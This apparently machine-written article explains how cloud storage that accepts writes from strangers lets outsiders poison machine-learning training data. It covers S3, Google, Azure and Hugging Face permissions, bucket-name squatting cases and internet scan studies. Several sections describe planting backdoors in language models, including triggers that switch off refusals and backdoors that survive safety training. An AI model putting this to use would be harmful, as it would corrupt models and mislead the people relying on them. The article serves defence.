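# Publicly writable training datasets as a supply-chain risk for machine learning

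## How training data in cloud storage can become a way into a model

A publicly writable training dataset is a set of files used to train a machine-learning model, kept in cloud storage whose settings let strangers add, replace or delete files. The model learns its rules from the examples in those files, unlike ordinary software, whose rules programmers write by hand. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, concluded in *AI Data Security* (2025) that anyone who can alter the data can alter how the resulting system decides.

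The phrase "publicly writable training dataset" goes back at least to May 2024, when the security company Palo Alto Networks used it in a datasheet, *Prisma Cloud AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*. Posture management software continuously checks a customer's cloud settings against rules, and the AI version also works out which datasets feed which models. The datasheet has a table of six risks the software can detect, including publicly writable training datasets. For that risk, the company promises to show which models train on the dataset and who can access them. The table is advertising and has no figure for how often customers have such a dataset, but at least one large security firm thought the fault worth a check of its own. Palo Alto Networks' *Implementing AI Security with Cortex Cloud AI-SPM* (2025) named data poisoning as the danger such datasets create.

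### Buckets, objects and keys

Object storage is a cloud service that holds files in named containers and serves them over the internet. Examples include Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage. *What is Amazon S3?*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls the container a bucket. It calls a file and its descriptive data, such as the date of its last change, an object. Microsoft calls a bucket a "container". Each object has a key, which is its name within the bucket. An ordinary S3 bucket is flat, so a key such as "support/clean/train.jsonl" is one long name, even though it looks like a path through folders. A "folder" is only the group of objects whose keys begin with the same characters, called the prefix.

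Every object has a web address that combines the bucket's name with the key. Anyone who knows or guesses the address can send a request to it, and the bucket's permissions normally determine whether the request succeeds. New S3 buckets are private, so strangers can get in only if someone has loosened a setting or granted access too broadly. Once an overwrite completes, AWS guarantees that any later read returns the new contents. The old contents survive only if the owner has turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies.

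### One dataset, from upload to deployed model

Suppose a retailer wants a language model that answers customers the way its best support staff do. Staff export two years of support conversations to a cloud storage bucket. A cleaning script removes names and duplicates and writes the rest to a new file in the same bucket. AWS's *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models* specifies a .jsonl file with one record per line for Bedrock, Amazon's service for using and adapting ready-made models. Here, each record would contain a customer's question and the answer the model should learn to give. An engineer then starts a fine-tuning job, which trains an existing model further on this dataset.

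The engineer gives the training job the address of the data. In the sample configuration in AWS's *Code samples for model customization*, that address is a bucket name followed by "train.jsonl". AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that the job downloads the input from the customer's bucket, trains the model, and places the finished model in a different bucket, which AWS controls. A stranger who can write to the retailer's bucket therefore has no access to the model file, but can still alter the model by changing the data the job trains on.

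SageMaker, Amazon's more general training service, lets an engineer point a training job at a prefix. According to AWS's *S3DataSource*, the job then uses every object whose key starts with that prefix, so an extra file there becomes training data without anyone editing a setting. The engineer can instead supply a manifest that lists the files to use, which keeps added files out. But the basic AWS manifest contains only names, not cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file's contents change), so the job will still use a file that a stranger has replaced under its old name. The manifest is also stored in S3, and a stranger who can write to that location can rewrite the list.

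Whether a replaced file reaches the model also depends on when it is replaced. According to AWS's *Setting up training jobs to access datasets*, SageMaker by default copies the whole dataset to the training machine before training begins, so later changes to the bucket don't affect that run. In "fast file" mode, the service lists the files at the start but fetches their contents only as the training script reads them, so a file replaced halfway through could still reach the model. If the retailer repeats the job every month from the same bucket, a stranger who misses one run can wait for the next.

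It also matters which file the stranger changes. An altered raw conversation still has to pass the cleaning script, but changes to the cleaned file go straight into training unless the retailer checks the data again just before. The NSA, CISA and FBI include this gap in their list of threats to AI data, describing it as a holder's failure to protect data sufficiently after taking it in.

After training, the retailer tests the model on examples it held back and, if the scores are good, lets customers use it. Someone may have tampered with those examples too. Bedrock customers also keep validation files in S3, and if those files share a bucket with the training file, anyone who can change the training file can change them as well.

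### Writable, readable and merely public

A dataset is publicly writable when anyone can add, replace or delete its files, either anonymously or with any free cloud account. Exposure is a broader term for any case where outsiders could write to the data, whether or not they have. A leaked password or signed link (a web address that carries its own permissions) can expose a bucket even when its settings look strict.

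If outsiders can only read the retailer's conversations, its customers lose their privacy but the model is unharmed. In *Protecting Azure AI services with Prisma Cloud AI-SPM*, Fortes, an engineer at Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this risk to confidential business data from the risk that a writable dataset poses to the model's integrity. Fortes illustrates the second risk with an attacker who replaces a fine-tuning file in Azure storage with an altered file of the same name, so that the model is next trained on the altered data. The example attributes the attack to anonymous access, but Azure's anonymous setting permits only reading, so the attacker would need another way to get write access. An attacker who can both read and write to the dataset can copy the format and tone of existing records, which makes forged ones harder to detect.

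Data from the open web is different because outsiders are meant to be able to write it, and poisoning web data relies on that. NSA, CISA and FBI describe attackers who buy expired domains that a published list of images still points to, or who edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots. Unlike the retailer, which can set the permissions on its own bucket, the compiler of a web dataset cannot set permissions on other people's sites. But the compiler has reason to expect bad data and filter for it, while the retailer may filter lightly because it regards the data as its own.

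The term also excludes an employee who misuses access that the company deliberately gave. Such an employee can copy the data or poison it as an outsider would. Closing the bucket to the public prevents neither, so the company needs other defences: narrower staff permissions, logs and a second person's approval.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the loss of safety

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the resulting model behaves worse, or behaves as the attacker wants. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, also counts erasing part of a dataset as poisoning. A stranger with permission to delete files can do that without knowing anything about machine learning.

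*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, separates poisoning that makes a model useless from poisoning that makes it serve the attacker. In one of the earliest cases of the first kind, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" stuffed with words that are common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Owners of a model poisoned this way lose money and trust, but they can usually see the loss of quality because accuracy falls on ordinary tests.

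A loss of safety is harder to see. In a targeted attack, the model fails on a few inputs the attacker chooses and works properly on the rest. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the idea, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier learned to put any image with the patch into a chosen class. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Poisoned data can also lead a coding model to suggest insecure code. A model with a backdoor can get normal scores on its usual tests, because testers who don't know the trigger wouldn't think to include it.

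Much of the research on targeted poisoning assumes an attacker who can alter examples but not their labels, because in many real systems someone else assigns the labels. In a writable fine-tuning file, the question and the desired answer sit on the same line, so an attacker can rewrite both. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites a result in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

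### Why this is a supply-chain risk

A supply-chain attack tampers with something the victim takes in from elsewhere rather than with the victim's own system. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) counts data among the components of that chain, along with computing power and human talent. An open training bucket exposes a model to this kind of attack, even if the data comes from another team in the same company. In the retailer's case, nobody has altered the training script or broken into a server. An engineer who compares this month's code with last month's finds no changes, because the tampering is in a file that the code reads.

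An attacker who can change the training data does not need access to the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, makes this point about web-scale data, and it also applies to data in a storage bucket. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents, shows something similar for fine-tuning. In one of its attacks, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies poisoned examples that a developer unknowingly trains on. This attacker has to know what the inputs look like and which actions the agent can take, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the bucket is publicly writable, the attacker does not need to pose as a data provider.

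NSA, CISA and FBI warn that bad data can compromise both the models that learn from it and any further models built on them. Suppose the retailer lends its model to a sister company, which fine-tunes it again on its own clean data. The sister company inherits a fault from a bucket it doesn't know about. The maker of the original model doesn't protect that bucket either. Under AWS's division of control, the maker controls the original model and its training data, while the customer controls the fine-tuning data and the customised model.

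### The links between an open bucket and harm

An open bucket is a long way from a harmful model. For planted behaviour to reach users, each link below has to hold.

| Link | What it requires | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage is open | Outsiders have permission to write | Internet scans; surveys of company cloud accounts |
| Someone finds it | A stranger learns the address | Decoy buckets, which researchers leave open on purpose; incidents |
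| Someone writes to it | The finder changes files and does not merely read them | Decoy buckets; incidents |
| A training job reads the change | The change is in the right place before the job reads it | Security tests; incidents; cloud documentation |
| Filters miss it | Cleaning and review leave the change in | Poisoning experiments that include filtering |
| The model learns it | The altered records shift the model's behaviour | Poisoning experiments |
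| Later training does not erase it | The behaviour outlasts further fine-tuning or safety training | Experiments that continue training after the poisoning |
| The model goes into use | The owner deploys it, tests notwithstanding | Incidents |

The probability of harm from a given bucket is the product of the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. If each of the eight links has a probability of 50 per cent, the probability of harm is about 0.4 per cent. If each has a probability of 90 per cent, it is about 43 per cent. Neither figure estimates the real risk, but the gap between them is a reason to be careful with any argument based on good evidence for one link and guesses about the rest. The probabilities also tend to rise and fall together. A passing vandal may write to a bucket without knowing that it feeds a model, whereas an attacker who has recognised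 a fine-tuning file can imitate its records and wait for the next run, which makes several links more likely at once.

An attacker can damage a model without adding anything to its training data. If a vandal deletes half the retailer's conversations and the training job runs on the rest, the model may get worse, and a filter for forged records won't detect the attack because there are none to find.

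A scan can count the storage buckets that accept writes, but it cannot establish that any of them feeds a training job. In a typical poisoning experiment, the researchers put the bad records into the training set themselves, so the experiment does not test the steps before the job reads them. Only a well-documented incident could trace a single change from the bucket to its effect on the model.

The scope of the experiments also calls for caution. Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering poisoned records out of a large training corpus may be very hard. A fine-tuning file of a few thousand lines is much easier to search. They also cite backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, but in those cases the attacker controlled the original model, which gives much more power than a stranger gets from an open bucket.

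## How storage comes to accept writes from strangers

New storage on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds is closed to outsiders by default. Outsiders can write to it when someone loosens a permission, or when a key or signed link reaches the wrong person. A stranger can also own the bucket itself by registering its name, if that name is free. Amazon S3 has two permission systems because AWS kept the original when it added a newer one, and either can let a stranger in.

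### The permission systems of Amazon S3

An access control list (ACL) belongs to a bucket or a single object and grants a few broad permissions to named AWS accounts or predefined groups. A bucket policy is a set of rules attached to a bucket, and it can specify much more precisely who may do what to which objects, and under what conditions. Companies also write account permissions, which AWS calls identity-based policies, for their staff and for roles. A role is an identity that software, such as a training job, uses.

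AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* describes two groups that include strangers. "All Users" means everyone on the internet, with or without an AWS account. "Authenticated Users" means every AWS account in the world, although the name sounds like it refers to the company's own staff. A request counts as authenticated if the sender has signed it with any account's credentials, and anyone can open an account for free.

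The WRITE ACL permission lets strangers add new objects to a bucket. According to AWS, it doesn't let them overwrite or delete objects that belong to someone else. This protects a training job that reads one named file, but not a SageMaker job that reads a whole prefix, which could include objects strangers have added.

WRITE_ACP, the permission to edit a bucket's ACL, amounts to permission to write. A stranger who has only WRITE_ACP can replace the ACL with one that grants WRITE to their own account, then upload a file. If the new ACL grants nothing to either public group, S3 no longer classifies it as public, even though the stranger can still write to the bucket.

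People probably create publicly writable ACLs through code more often than through the web console. AWS has a preset called "public-read-write", which a script can apply with one request header. AWS's console instructions list only read permissions for the two public groups and warn against ever granting public write access.

### How S3 decides when the rules disagree

S3 checks all the relevant rules each time it receives a request. As AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* explains, a user or role needs permission from its own AWS account and from the account that owns the bucket. An explicit deny from the bucket's owner blocks the request even if other rules allow it. If no rule allows the request, S3 refuses it.

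Strangers can give themselves permission from their own AWS accounts, and anonymous requests don't need account permission. Whether an upload succeeds therefore depends on the bucket owner's rules, and a single permissive rule is enough. AWS's *Policies and permissions in Amazon S3* confirms that anonymous uploads succeed if the bucket has a public policy or if its ACL gives everyone WRITE. The table below shows the results for a bucket with ACLs enabled and no other safeguards.

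| Bucket policy | Bucket ACL | Anonymous upload |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention outsiders | Owner only | Refused |
| Doesn't mention outsiders | WRITE for All Users | Accepted |
| Allows everyone to upload | Owner only | Accepted |
| Denies uploads by outsiders | WRITE for All Users | Refused |

An engineer who reads only the bucket policy could believe that a bucket is closed while its ACL leaves it open.

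Owners can turn off ACLs with a setting called "bucket owner enforced". AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation* explains that S3 then ignores ACLs and that the bucket's owner automatically owns every object in it. This stops strangers from writing to the bucket through an ACL. But if the bucket policy still lets them write, the setting also makes their uploads easier to train on. With ACLs on, a file belongs to the account that uploaded it, and the bucket's owner can delete the file but may not be able to read it, so a training job could fail when it reaches a stranger's file. A careful attacker would avoid that by granting the owner full control during the upload, which is unnecessary with ACLs off.

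### A policy that opens a folder of training files

Suppose the retailer with the customer-service model hires a labelling firm to correct the answers in its training data. An engineer wants the firm to upload its corrections without the trouble of arranging accounts, and attaches this policy to the bucket:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
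    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::retailer-data/support/clean/*"
  }]
}
```

The "Principal" line sets who gets access, and the asterisk means everyone, including people without an AWS account. "s3:PutObject" is the permission to upload. The "Resource" line limits that permission to objects whose keys begin with "support/clean/". The policy does not mention the labelling firm. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* gives a nearly identical statement as an example of a public policy.

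Anyone who learns the bucket's name can now add "support/clean/extra.jsonl", and a job that reads the whole folder will train on it. They can also replace the retailer's own "support/clean/train.jsonl" by uploading a file with the same name, because s3:PutObject covers existing keys as well as new ones. The ability to overwrite the retailer's files makes this policy more dangerous than a WRITE grant in an ACL.

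The policy doesn't let strangers list or read the folder, so they would have to guess the file's name and format. Neither is hard to guess, since AWS's sample code uses "train.jsonl" and its documentation describes the format. Strangers can't delete files either, but replacing one with an empty file does much the same damage.

The engineer could have replaced the asterisk with the labelling firm's account number. A condition limiting access to one private network would also stop S3 from classifying the policy as public. S3 would still classify it as public if the condition used a wildcard, such as one matching any network whose identifier begins with "vpc-".

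### The four Block Public Access settings

In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, four settings that override ACLs and policies. An owner can apply them to one bucket or a whole account, and a company with many accounts can apply all four across its accounts. If the settings differ between levels, S3 uses the strictest combination.

According to AWS's *PublicAccessBlockConfiguration*, the BlockPublicAcls setting rejects requests to put a public ACL on a bucket or object, as well as uploads that include a public ACL. Public ACLs already in place keep working.

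IgnorePublicAcls deals with those. S3 disregards every public ACL on the bucket and its objects, old or new, but doesn't delete any of them.

BlockPublicPolicy stops anyone from attaching a public bucket policy. It would have rejected the retailer's policy, but it has no effect on a public policy already in place. AWS recommends turning it on for the whole account, because someone who can edit a bucket's policy could otherwise use that permission to turn the setting off for that bucket.

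RestrictPublicBuckets limits the harm from an existing public policy by allowing only AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account to use the access the policy grants. The setting also blocks outside accounts that the policy names individually. If the retailer's policy had one statement for the labelling firm's account and another for everyone, the firm would lose access until somebody deleted the public statement.

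An S3 bucket that is already open stays open if the owner turns on only BlockPublicAcls and BlockPublicPolicy. IgnorePublicAcls and RestrictPublicBuckets close it, but the old grants take effect again if someone later turns those settings off. An administrator may not know that a public grant is still in the ACL, because while IgnorePublicAcls is on, the usual request for a bucket's ACL returns only the permissions in force.

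### What the settings do not stop

Block Public Access acts only on rules that S3 classifies as public, so it doesn't stop a stranger who has a leaked access key. S3 can't distinguish the stranger's requests from those of the employee or role that the key belongs to, so the stranger can overwrite the training file if that employee or role has permission to.

Signed links, called presigned URLs in S3, can also let strangers write to a bucket. Someone with access to the bucket creates a link for one action on one object, such as uploading "train.jsonl", and anyone who has the link can then perform that action with the creator's permission. AWS limits these links to seven days, and a link stops working sooner if the credentials behind it expire. Until then, a stranger who finds a copy in a chat message or log file can use it to upload data.

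S3 also allows grants to a named outside account, because it doesn't class a fixed account number as public. The outside account can share the permission with its own users, but not with a third account. If the retailer names the labelling firm's account, the training file's safety depends partly on how well the firm protects its staff's passwords and keys.

Policies that admit requests by network address can also admit strangers. S3 classifies such a policy as public only if its address range is broader than a /8, which contains about 16.8 million addresses. If a cloud provider owns part of the allowed range, a stranger may be able to rent a server with an address inside it.

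### The change of defaults in 2023

According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, by 27 April 2023 AWS had turned on all four Block Public Access settings and disabled ACLs for new buckets in every region. Buckets created in the web console already had these defaults, so the change mattered most for buckets created by scripts and templates. A careless ACL or policy can no longer open such a bucket unless someone first removes the block.

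Anyone with the right permissions can still open storage to public writes. One call deletes the block on public access, and another re-enables ACLs. A team whose old setup script stopped working in 2023 may well have added those calls to get it running again.

AWS left older buckets unchanged, as its *Advanced Notice* (2022) had said it would. Its security guidance page *ACCT.08* warns that users can still make a bucket public by mistake if it was created before 28 April 2023 and nobody has turned on Block Public Access. These buckets aren't necessarily public, but some may have a forgotten public ACL or policy. A company that has collected training data for many years could easily have some of it in such a bucket.

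### Google Cloud Storage

Google Cloud Storage also has ACLs, but it mainly controls access by giving people and groups roles, which are sets of permissions. The group "allUsers" means anyone on the internet. "allAuthenticatedUsers" means anyone signed in to a Google account, including a personal Gmail account, so the name is as misleading as Amazon's "Authenticated Users".

The role that the owner gives the group determines what strangers can do. Storage Object Creator lets them add files but not replace existing ones, because replacing a file on Google's service also requires permission to delete. Storage Object User lets them add, replace and delete files.

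Google's counterpart to Block Public Access is a single setting, public access prevention. It blocks new grants to the two groups and overrides any existing ones. As on S3, signed links and grants to named accounts still work.

### Azure and its signed links

Azure's anonymous access is read-only, as the security company Tenable notes, and Microsoft's *Remediate anonymous read access to blob data (classic deployments)* states that it is off by default. Owners can also block it for a whole storage account, which groups containers, by setting AllowBlobPublicAccess to false. Microsoft says every request for the account's files then needs authorisation, whatever the settings of individual containers. To change files, an outsider needs an account key, a signed link or a role assigned to their identity.

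Each Azure storage account has two keys, and either gives full access to everything in the account. A shared access signature (SAS) lets the owner share access through a link without handing over a key. The link includes the permitted actions, the files they apply to and usually an expiry date. The creator's computer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from these details and adds it to the link. When someone uses the link, Azure repeats the calculation and accepts the request only if the signatures match.

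Someone with a read-only link can't turn it into a write link by editing the address, because the signature would no longer match. But Azure doesn't need to store the links, so it can't give an administrator a list of those in circulation.

The security company Wiz distinguishes three kinds of SAS in Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
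|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Can cover the whole storage account | Part of one storage service, such as a container or file | A container or file, within the creator's own permissions |
| Expiry | No built-in limit | No built-in limit | Seven days at most |
| Visibility | Azure has no record that anyone created it | The same, though owners can see any stored access policy it uses | Azure ties it to the creator's identity |
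| Revocation | Replace the account key, which cancels every link signed with it | Change or delete the stored access policy; without one, replace the key | Revoke the creator's signing key or remove the creator's permissions |

Wiz calls the account SAS the most popular kind of SAS token, and it is also the hardest to control. An account SAS with full permissions and a distant expiry date gives about the same access as the account key, while the storage account still looks private in its settings. Replacing the key to cancel one leaked link also breaks the links that legitimate partners use, which may tempt an owner to delay replacing the key.

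A stored access policy avoids this problem for a service SAS by keeping the terms of the link on Azure's servers, where the owner can change them. A user delegation SAS is also safer, because it relies on the creator's own sign-in and expires within a week. But a week can be long enough for a stranger to alter a file before the next training run.

### Write tokens on dataset hubs

Many teams keep datasets on hubs such as Hugging Face, which are websites for sharing data and models. Anyone can read a public dataset there, but strangers can only propose changes, which the owner accepts or rejects. To change the files directly, a person needs write access to the dataset or an access token from someone who has it. A token is a string of characters that software uses in place of a password.

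A general "write" token on Hugging Face lets its holder change everything its creator can change, including datasets that belong to the creator's employer. A fine-grained token covers only the datasets and models that the creator selects. If an engineer leaves a general write token in a public notebook, strangers may be able to edit many of the company's datasets at once, even though the settings of those datasets would look normal.

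Hugging Face keeps datasets under version control, so each change normally leaves a record and the earlier version remains available. But a training script gets the latest version unless it requests a particular past version by its identifier, so it can pick up a change that a stranger made a minute earlier.

### Bucket names that strangers can register

Most S3 buckets share a single global pool of names. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns that after an owner deletes a bucket, anyone can create a new one with the same name and may receive requests meant for the old one. The new owner sets the permissions, so the original owner's no longer matter. If the retailer deletes an old training bucket but forgets a monthly job that reads from it, a stranger who registers the name can supply the entire dataset.

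Software often keeps requesting files from buckets that no longer exist. In *8 Million Requests Later*, the security company watchTowr describes registering about 150 abandoned bucket names that governments, companies and open-source projects had once used. The exercise cost a little over $400, and in two months the buckets received more than eight million requests for software updates, virtual machine images and other files.

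The researchers were looking mainly for software and its documentation, so their count doesn't show how often the same mistake occurs in training jobs. But AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* lists training job configurations among the places where an old bucket name may remain. It recommends keeping an old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty, as the safest way to stop others from taking the name.

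A stranger can also register a bucket name before its intended owner does. Some cloud services automatically create buckets with predictable names. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* showed how an attacker could exploit this in SageMaker Canvas, Amazon's tool for building models without writing code. Canvas named its bucket "sagemaker-" followed by the region and the customer's 12-digit account number. Account numbers are not secret, and Aqua Security mentions a researcher who collected nearly 197,000 of them.

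The attacker would create the bucket in a region the customer had not yet used, and set its permissions to let the customer's software read and write there. When the customer later imported a dataset in that region, Canvas would save it in the attacker's bucket, where the attacker could copy or change the data before Canvas read it back. AWS fixed the fault in March 2024, about five weeks after Aqua Security reported it.

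Google's software had a similar fault two years later. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) examined the Python toolkit for Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the toolkit built a bucket name from the project's identifier and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Hadad created the bucket first and opened it to "allAuthenticatedUsers" so that the victim's software could write to it. An automatic function then replaced the uploaded model in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it.

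This attack changed a finished model rather than its training data, but a dataset in someone else's bucket would be just as easy to replace. Google completed its fix in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers saw no sign of real attacks. NIST's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* records a separate fault in Vertex AI Experiments that also came from predictable bucket names and let attackers steal and poison models. Google had patched that fault by February 2026, according to *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE.

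*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced bucket names that only one AWS account can use. These names end with the account number and region, and nobody else can register them even after the owner deletes the bucket. The feature is optional, and AWS can't rename existing buckets, so existing datasets stay under their old bucket names unless the owner copies them to a new bucket.

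### Why people open storage

People who open a bucket usually want to give access to a particular group, but they choose a setting that covers far more people. *It's Raining Buckets*, by the security company Censys, describes an owner who wants colleagues with AWS accounts to read some files, selects "Authenticated Users" and opens the bucket to anyone with an AWS account. This owner grants only read access, but the same mistake with WRITE permission would let strangers add files.

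Companies that collect training data have many reasons to let outsiders write to their storage. Labelling firms have to return their labels, and contractors have to deliver the files they have cleaned. A company that collects photos or recordings from its customers' phones may find an open upload folder cheaper than a server to receive them. An asterisk in the storage policy gives everyone write access immediately, while setting up accounts for all these people takes time and may need another team's approval.

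Storage can also become writable when a team publishes data and grants more access than it meant to. Microsoft's AI researchers shared a SAS link so that outsiders could download their models, which requires only read permission, but the link gave full control of a storage account. An engineer whose training job fails with an "access denied" error may also widen the permissions until the job runs, and after that nobody has an urgent reason to narrow them again.

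## Internet scans and decoy buckets

Outside researchers have difficulty measuring how often such mistakes leave storage open to writes, because there is no public list of bucket names and they must find a bucket before they can test what strangers can do there. Since 2018 several teams have scanned for buckets on a large scale and found thousands that accept writes from anyone. Others have set up decoy buckets to record who visits and what they change. Almost all the figures for write access date from before April 2023, when AWS changed its defaults for new buckets, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is today.

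Most of these studies call a bucket "public" if anyone can list its file names. This definition includes some buckets that the public can't write to and leaves out some writable buckets whose file names can't be listed.

### The first large scans

The French security company HTTPCS produced one of the earliest figures in 2018. According to Tripwire, 10 per cent of the 100,000 S3 buckets it examined gave strangers some kind of access. A fifth of those were writable, or 1 in 50 of all the buckets, as Bitdefender put it. Tripwire doesn't explain how HTTPCS tested for write access, so the figure is hard to check.

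Continella, Polino and colleagues described their scan much more fully in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*. Between February and June 2018 they collected about 8.8 million possible bucket names. A program generated most of them from three- and four-letter combinations and dictionary words, often with a letter dropped or doubled. They also took names from the home pages of the million most visited websites and from passive DNS records, logs of internet address look-ups that security companies collect. They sent a request to each possible bucket's address and found that 240,461 of the buckets existed.

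To test for write access, the team tried to upload a small text file that explained the fault and how to fix it. The file had a long random name so that it wouldn't overwrite anything. The upload succeeded on 6,599 buckets, or 2.74 per cent of those that existed. A real upload is a strong test because S3 applies all its rules to it, including bucket policies that an outsider can't read. But the team tested only whether they could add a file. A stranger could have added training files to any of these buckets, but some may have protected existing files from being overwritten.

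The team could also read the ACLs of 13,046 buckets, and 3,415 of those let anonymous users edit the ACL. A few of these gave outsiders no write permission, but a stranger could have edited the ACL to get it and later restored the original, so an owner who checked the settings afterwards would have seen no sign of the change. The great majority of the buckets with readable ACLs also had access logging turned off.

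The writable buckets held about 755 million files, including 235 million .jpg images and 1.6 million .json files. Machine-learning teams keep training data in both formats, but websites and ordinary software use them too. For privacy reasons, Continella and colleagues looked only at file names, so they couldn't tell training photos from an online shop's product pictures. But they could identify buckets that supplied websites, because a web page contains the addresses of the files it loads. They found 175 sites whose appearance an intruder could have altered through a writable bucket. An outsider usually can't trace training jobs this way, because the data's address is in a company's private code or settings.

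### How Stratosphere guesses bucket names

In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the name generator from the 2018 study and found that over 99 per cent of its correct guesses were three or four characters long. In passive DNS and web search data, 98 per cent of bucket names were longer than four characters. Guessing mostly short names skews a scan's results, because listable buckets with sensitive files or faulty permissions were twice as likely as other listable buckets to have a name that was hard to guess.

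The Stratosphere system guesses bucket names using methods from password cracking. It starts with real names collected from passive DNS records, Bing and public code on GitHub. People tend to build bucket names from common parts in a common order. Five patterns accounted for 60 per cent of the collected names, and the 100 most common parts appeared in a quarter of them.

Cable and colleagues tried five ways of generating new names, including a neural network. The most successful method splits each known name into parts and labels each part by type, so "retailer-images-2020" becomes the template "word-word-number". To generate a new name, such as "clinic-backup-2019", it picks a template and fills each slot with a part of the right type, favouring common templates and parts. Stratosphere then sends a request to the new name's address, and the reply shows whether the bucket exists and whether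 strangers can list its files. Names that turn out to be real can be used as examples for the next round of guesses.

This generator found nearly 287,000 buckets from 14.7 million guesses, a success rate of about 2 per cent. Guessing takes little effort, so even a low success rate can yield many buckets. By combining all their generators and other sources, the team collected 2.1 million buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba, but they did not scan Azure. Guessing also works badly against long random names, so the sample probably has too few buckets with such names.

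### Write access among the 2.1 million buckets

Cable and colleagues did not upload anything to other people's buckets. They looked for write permissions in the ACLs that strangers could read, with these results for listable buckets:

| Cloud | Listable buckets with a readable ACL | Writable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25,587 | 3,429 | 13% |
| Google | 13,539 | 818 | 6% |
| Alibaba | 123 | 70 | 57% |

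These percentages cover only buckets whose ACLs strangers could read. That was about a quarter of the listable S3 buckets, so the 13 per cent figure can't be applied to all S3 buckets, or even to all listable ones. On Alibaba it was half of one per cent, so the 57 per cent figure describes 70 buckets out of 123 and is little help in judging the rest. Buckets with readable ACLs are also likely to be more open than average, because their owners have already given strangers one unusual permission. Some owners may have done so by granting everyone full control, which includes writing.

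The method also misses some writable buckets. An ACL doesn't show whether a bucket policy gives strangers access, as the retailer's policy for its labelling firm did. Some buckets also accept uploads while hiding their file lists, and Cable and colleagues found 566 of these on Amazon and 66 on Google. Adding them to the table gives 4,949 writable buckets, or about 0.24 per cent of the 2.1 million. That share is far below the 2.74 per cent that accepted an upload in 2018, but it is a minimum because ACLs were readable for only about 8 per cent of the sample.

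The study treats the same 3,429 Amazon buckets as open to deletion. But the WRITE permission in an ACL covers only new files, so it is safer to read the figure as a count of buckets that strangers could add files to.

On Amazon, buckets updated within the past year were about four times as likely to have a dangerous permission as those last updated ten years earlier. Cable and colleagues suggest that Amazon's increasingly complex permission system partly caused this, and they found no such trend on Google. Amazon's new defaults in 2023 may have reversed the trend, but the study was done too early to show whether they did.

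The team also sorted buckets by their contents and found that those holding mostly logs were the most likely to be writable. It had no category for training data and would probably have classed a training set as "raw data" or "images", along with database exports and website pictures. The results of this scan, too, therefore don't show how many writable buckets held data used to train a model.

### Warning files in other people's buckets

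Strangers had already written to some of the buckets that Stratosphere found. Among the 100 files that appeared in the most buckets, Cable and colleagues recognised six messages warning owners that their storage was writable. They counted 7,475 copies of these messages in 4,769 listable buckets, almost all on Amazon. More than half of the copies dated from five days in a ten-year period, which suggests that a few people had scanned for writable buckets in bulk.

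These warnings are strong evidence that strangers find and write to real storage, because leaving one requires doing both. The 4,769 buckets are about 3 per cent of the study's roughly 173,000 listable buckets. (The study's introduction gives this as 3 per cent of all *vulnerable* buckets, but the counts don't fit.) The true number of buckets with unwanted files must be higher, since the search could find only files that appeared in many places. Forged records for one company's training set would normally be in one bucket, so this method would miss them.

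In 46 per cent of cases, the owner went on uploading files after the warning arrived, for anything from a week to eight years. Cable and colleagues infer that the owners hadn't noticed it. That is plausible, although a scheduled program can also keep uploading after somebody has read the warning. Either way, an unexpected file often stayed in a bucket that was still in use, and a forged training file might too.

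When the team rescanned the listable buckets a month later, those with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have been closed or deleted as unwarned buckets last updated that year. Buckets with warnings from 2019 or earlier were up to seven times less likely to have been closed or deleted than unwarned buckets, probably because owners who pay attention to such messages had closed their buckets years before, leaving mainly the owners who don't.

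Contacting a person directly seems to work better. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched open buckets for working passwords and keys. With the help of a volunteer security organisation, they traced and emailed the owners in 160 cases, and 95 of the leaks were at least partly fixed. The comparison with Stratosphere is rough, because a leaked key is more alarming than a loose permission, and because El Yadmani and colleagues followed their cases for five months, while the Stratosphere team waited one month before scanning again.

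### Scans since the change of defaults

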